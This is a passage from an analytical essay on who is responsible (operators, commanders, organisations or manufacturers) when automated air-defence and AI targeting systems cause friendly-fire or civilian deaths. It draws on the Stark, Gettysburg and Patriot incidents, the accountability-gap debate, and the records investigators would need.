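Some operators have no such choice. An officer who sees only a name and a score has no independent basis for judging the machine's output, whereas the Australian trainees could judge a labelled video for themselves.

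The Gettysburg finding also has a weakness, which is that information held somewhere in the strike group may not have reached the captain. According to TWZ, the sailors on watch did not know that the IFF system had failed, because reports of its faults had not gone up the chain properly. A fair judgement of an operator has to start from what they knew, how long they had to decide and whether they could refuse. Even when an operator had a real choice, others can share the blame. A captain can be at fault for firing, and an admiral for sending out a strike group that had barely trained together.

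### When poor training is an excuse

The US Manual for Courts-Martial distinguishes ineptitude from dereliction. In its example, a recruit who tries hard throughout rifle training but fails to qualify has committed no offence. By the same reasoning, an operator who did their honest best with a confusing track should not be punished for lacking a skill that nobody had taught them, when someone else had decided they were ready for the console.

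Inadequate training is a weaker excuse if the operator knew they were unprepared and said nothing, or if the task needed no special skill. For example, a sailor doesn't need training on automation bias to know that he should find a replacement before leaving a defensive gun.

It is also weaker for a captain, whose job includes training the crew. Sharp's board blamed Brindel for allowing Stark's air-defence readiness "to disintegrate", according to the Los Angeles Times. The Gettysburg investigators similarly faulted the captain because he could have understood and reduced his crew's weaknesses. But a captain can't run exercises that the fleet has cancelled.

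An organisation is most to blame for poor training when it knew about the problem. The battery that shot down the Tornado apparently had no warning of how broadly the software defined a missile. The Army is less to blame if it didn't know either, but Patriot units had been reporting false missile tracks before the invasion, and exercises had repeatedly exposed the IFF problems. Officials who certify crews after such warnings have less excuse than the crews.

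Hawley calls the Patriot shootdowns "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow for failures that a system's own characteristics make inevitable. If he is right, punishing whoever was on duty will not prevent the next one. Much of the responsibility would then move up the chain of command, to the people who chose to use the system in crowded skies.

A good training record weakens the operator's excuse and strengthens the organisation's defence, so each side has a motive to describe the same course differently. The organisation may say that the course covered the fault, while the operator may say that the fault was only one slide in a two-hour briefing. Results from a test that included the fault can settle this dispute in a way that attendance sheets can't.

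### The dispute over an accountability gap

Human Rights Watch says that military AI creates an "accountability gap" that keeps victims from getting redress. It blames opaque software, secrecy, and the way companies license and contract for these systems. It calls for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states can guarantee, among other things, that people can trace and explain what a system did. It also wants states to work out how existing law applies and where they need new law.

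The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that legal duties in war belong to people, who can't transfer them to a machine. In 2021 it nevertheless called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons, including bans on unpredictable ones and on those that target people. Its work on decision-support software has concentrated on preserving human judgement.

Governments in the UN talks agreed in 2019 that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability can't pass to machines. They disagree about whether that principle needs a treaty. The United States opposes a binding agreement and has long maintained that existing law is adequate.

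Several military lawyers see no gap in accountability, or only a small one. Michael Schmitt, a former US Air Force lawyer, argued in 2013 that a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon knowing it can't identify civilians is as responsible as they would be with any other weapon. Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force general and lawyer, subtitled a 2016 article on the question "Much Ado about Nothing?"

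Schmitt's example is an easy case because the commander knows the weapon is unfit. It is harder to hold anyone responsible for a civilian's death when the system usually works and an analyst, an imagery specialist, a lawyer and a commander each reasonably assume that someone else has checked, because none of them is careless enough to convict.

The law has never treated every honest mistake as a crime, and nobody was convicted over the Iranian airliner. This gap in criminal law existed before AI, but AI probably widens it by multiplying the number of targets and making errors harder to trace. Convicting operators for honest mistakes would be a poor way to close it. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would have to pay for serious violations involving autonomous weapons even if nobody acted wilfully. This would help victims without making an operator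 the scapegoat, but states would have to accept it, and the states that use such weapons most have the least reason to agree.

### The records an investigator would need

To decide between the operator, the commander and the manufacturer, an investigator needs more than a log of who pressed the button.

| Question | Records that would help answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the operator see? | A replay of the screen, including alerts and sensor faults |
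| Was there time to check? | Times of each recommendation and response, and the number of targets waiting |
| Could the operator say no? | Orders, the error rate the commander accepted, and what happened after earlier rejections |
| Had the operator learned about the fault? | Course material, results on planted errors, and fault notices received |
| Did the organisation know about it? | Test results and earlier fault reports, with the names of those who read them |
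| Did the manufacturer cause it? | The software version, its specifications, and any warnings from the company |

Small gaps in these records can matter. Investigators reconstructed the attack on Stark using radio recordings from another frigate, and had to move some of the times by a minute. Only about two minutes passed between the tactical action officer noticing the jet's turn and the first hit, so a one-minute error could change a judgement about whether he reacted too slowly.

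Investigators also need witnesses who will talk. The US Naval Institute noted that the Navy's Stark inquiry cross-examined all the participants, while a parallel congressional inquiry interviewed only enlisted sailors. The officers under investigation had declined, on their lawyers' advice, to give statements to the congressional staff. American services try to address this problem through separate safety investigations, in which they can promise not to use witnesses' statements for discipline. This makes witnesses more likely to be candid, but it also keeps some of the best evidence from the public and victims' families.

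Secrecy about the outcome also does harm. The Gettysburg investigators found that aircrew had described the shootdown to squadron mates partly because they saw no sign of accountability or of action to prevent another, and that these accounts later reached social media. The Navy could withhold individuals' names and still publish its conclusions about each level of command, so that other crews would know which decisions it considered wrong.
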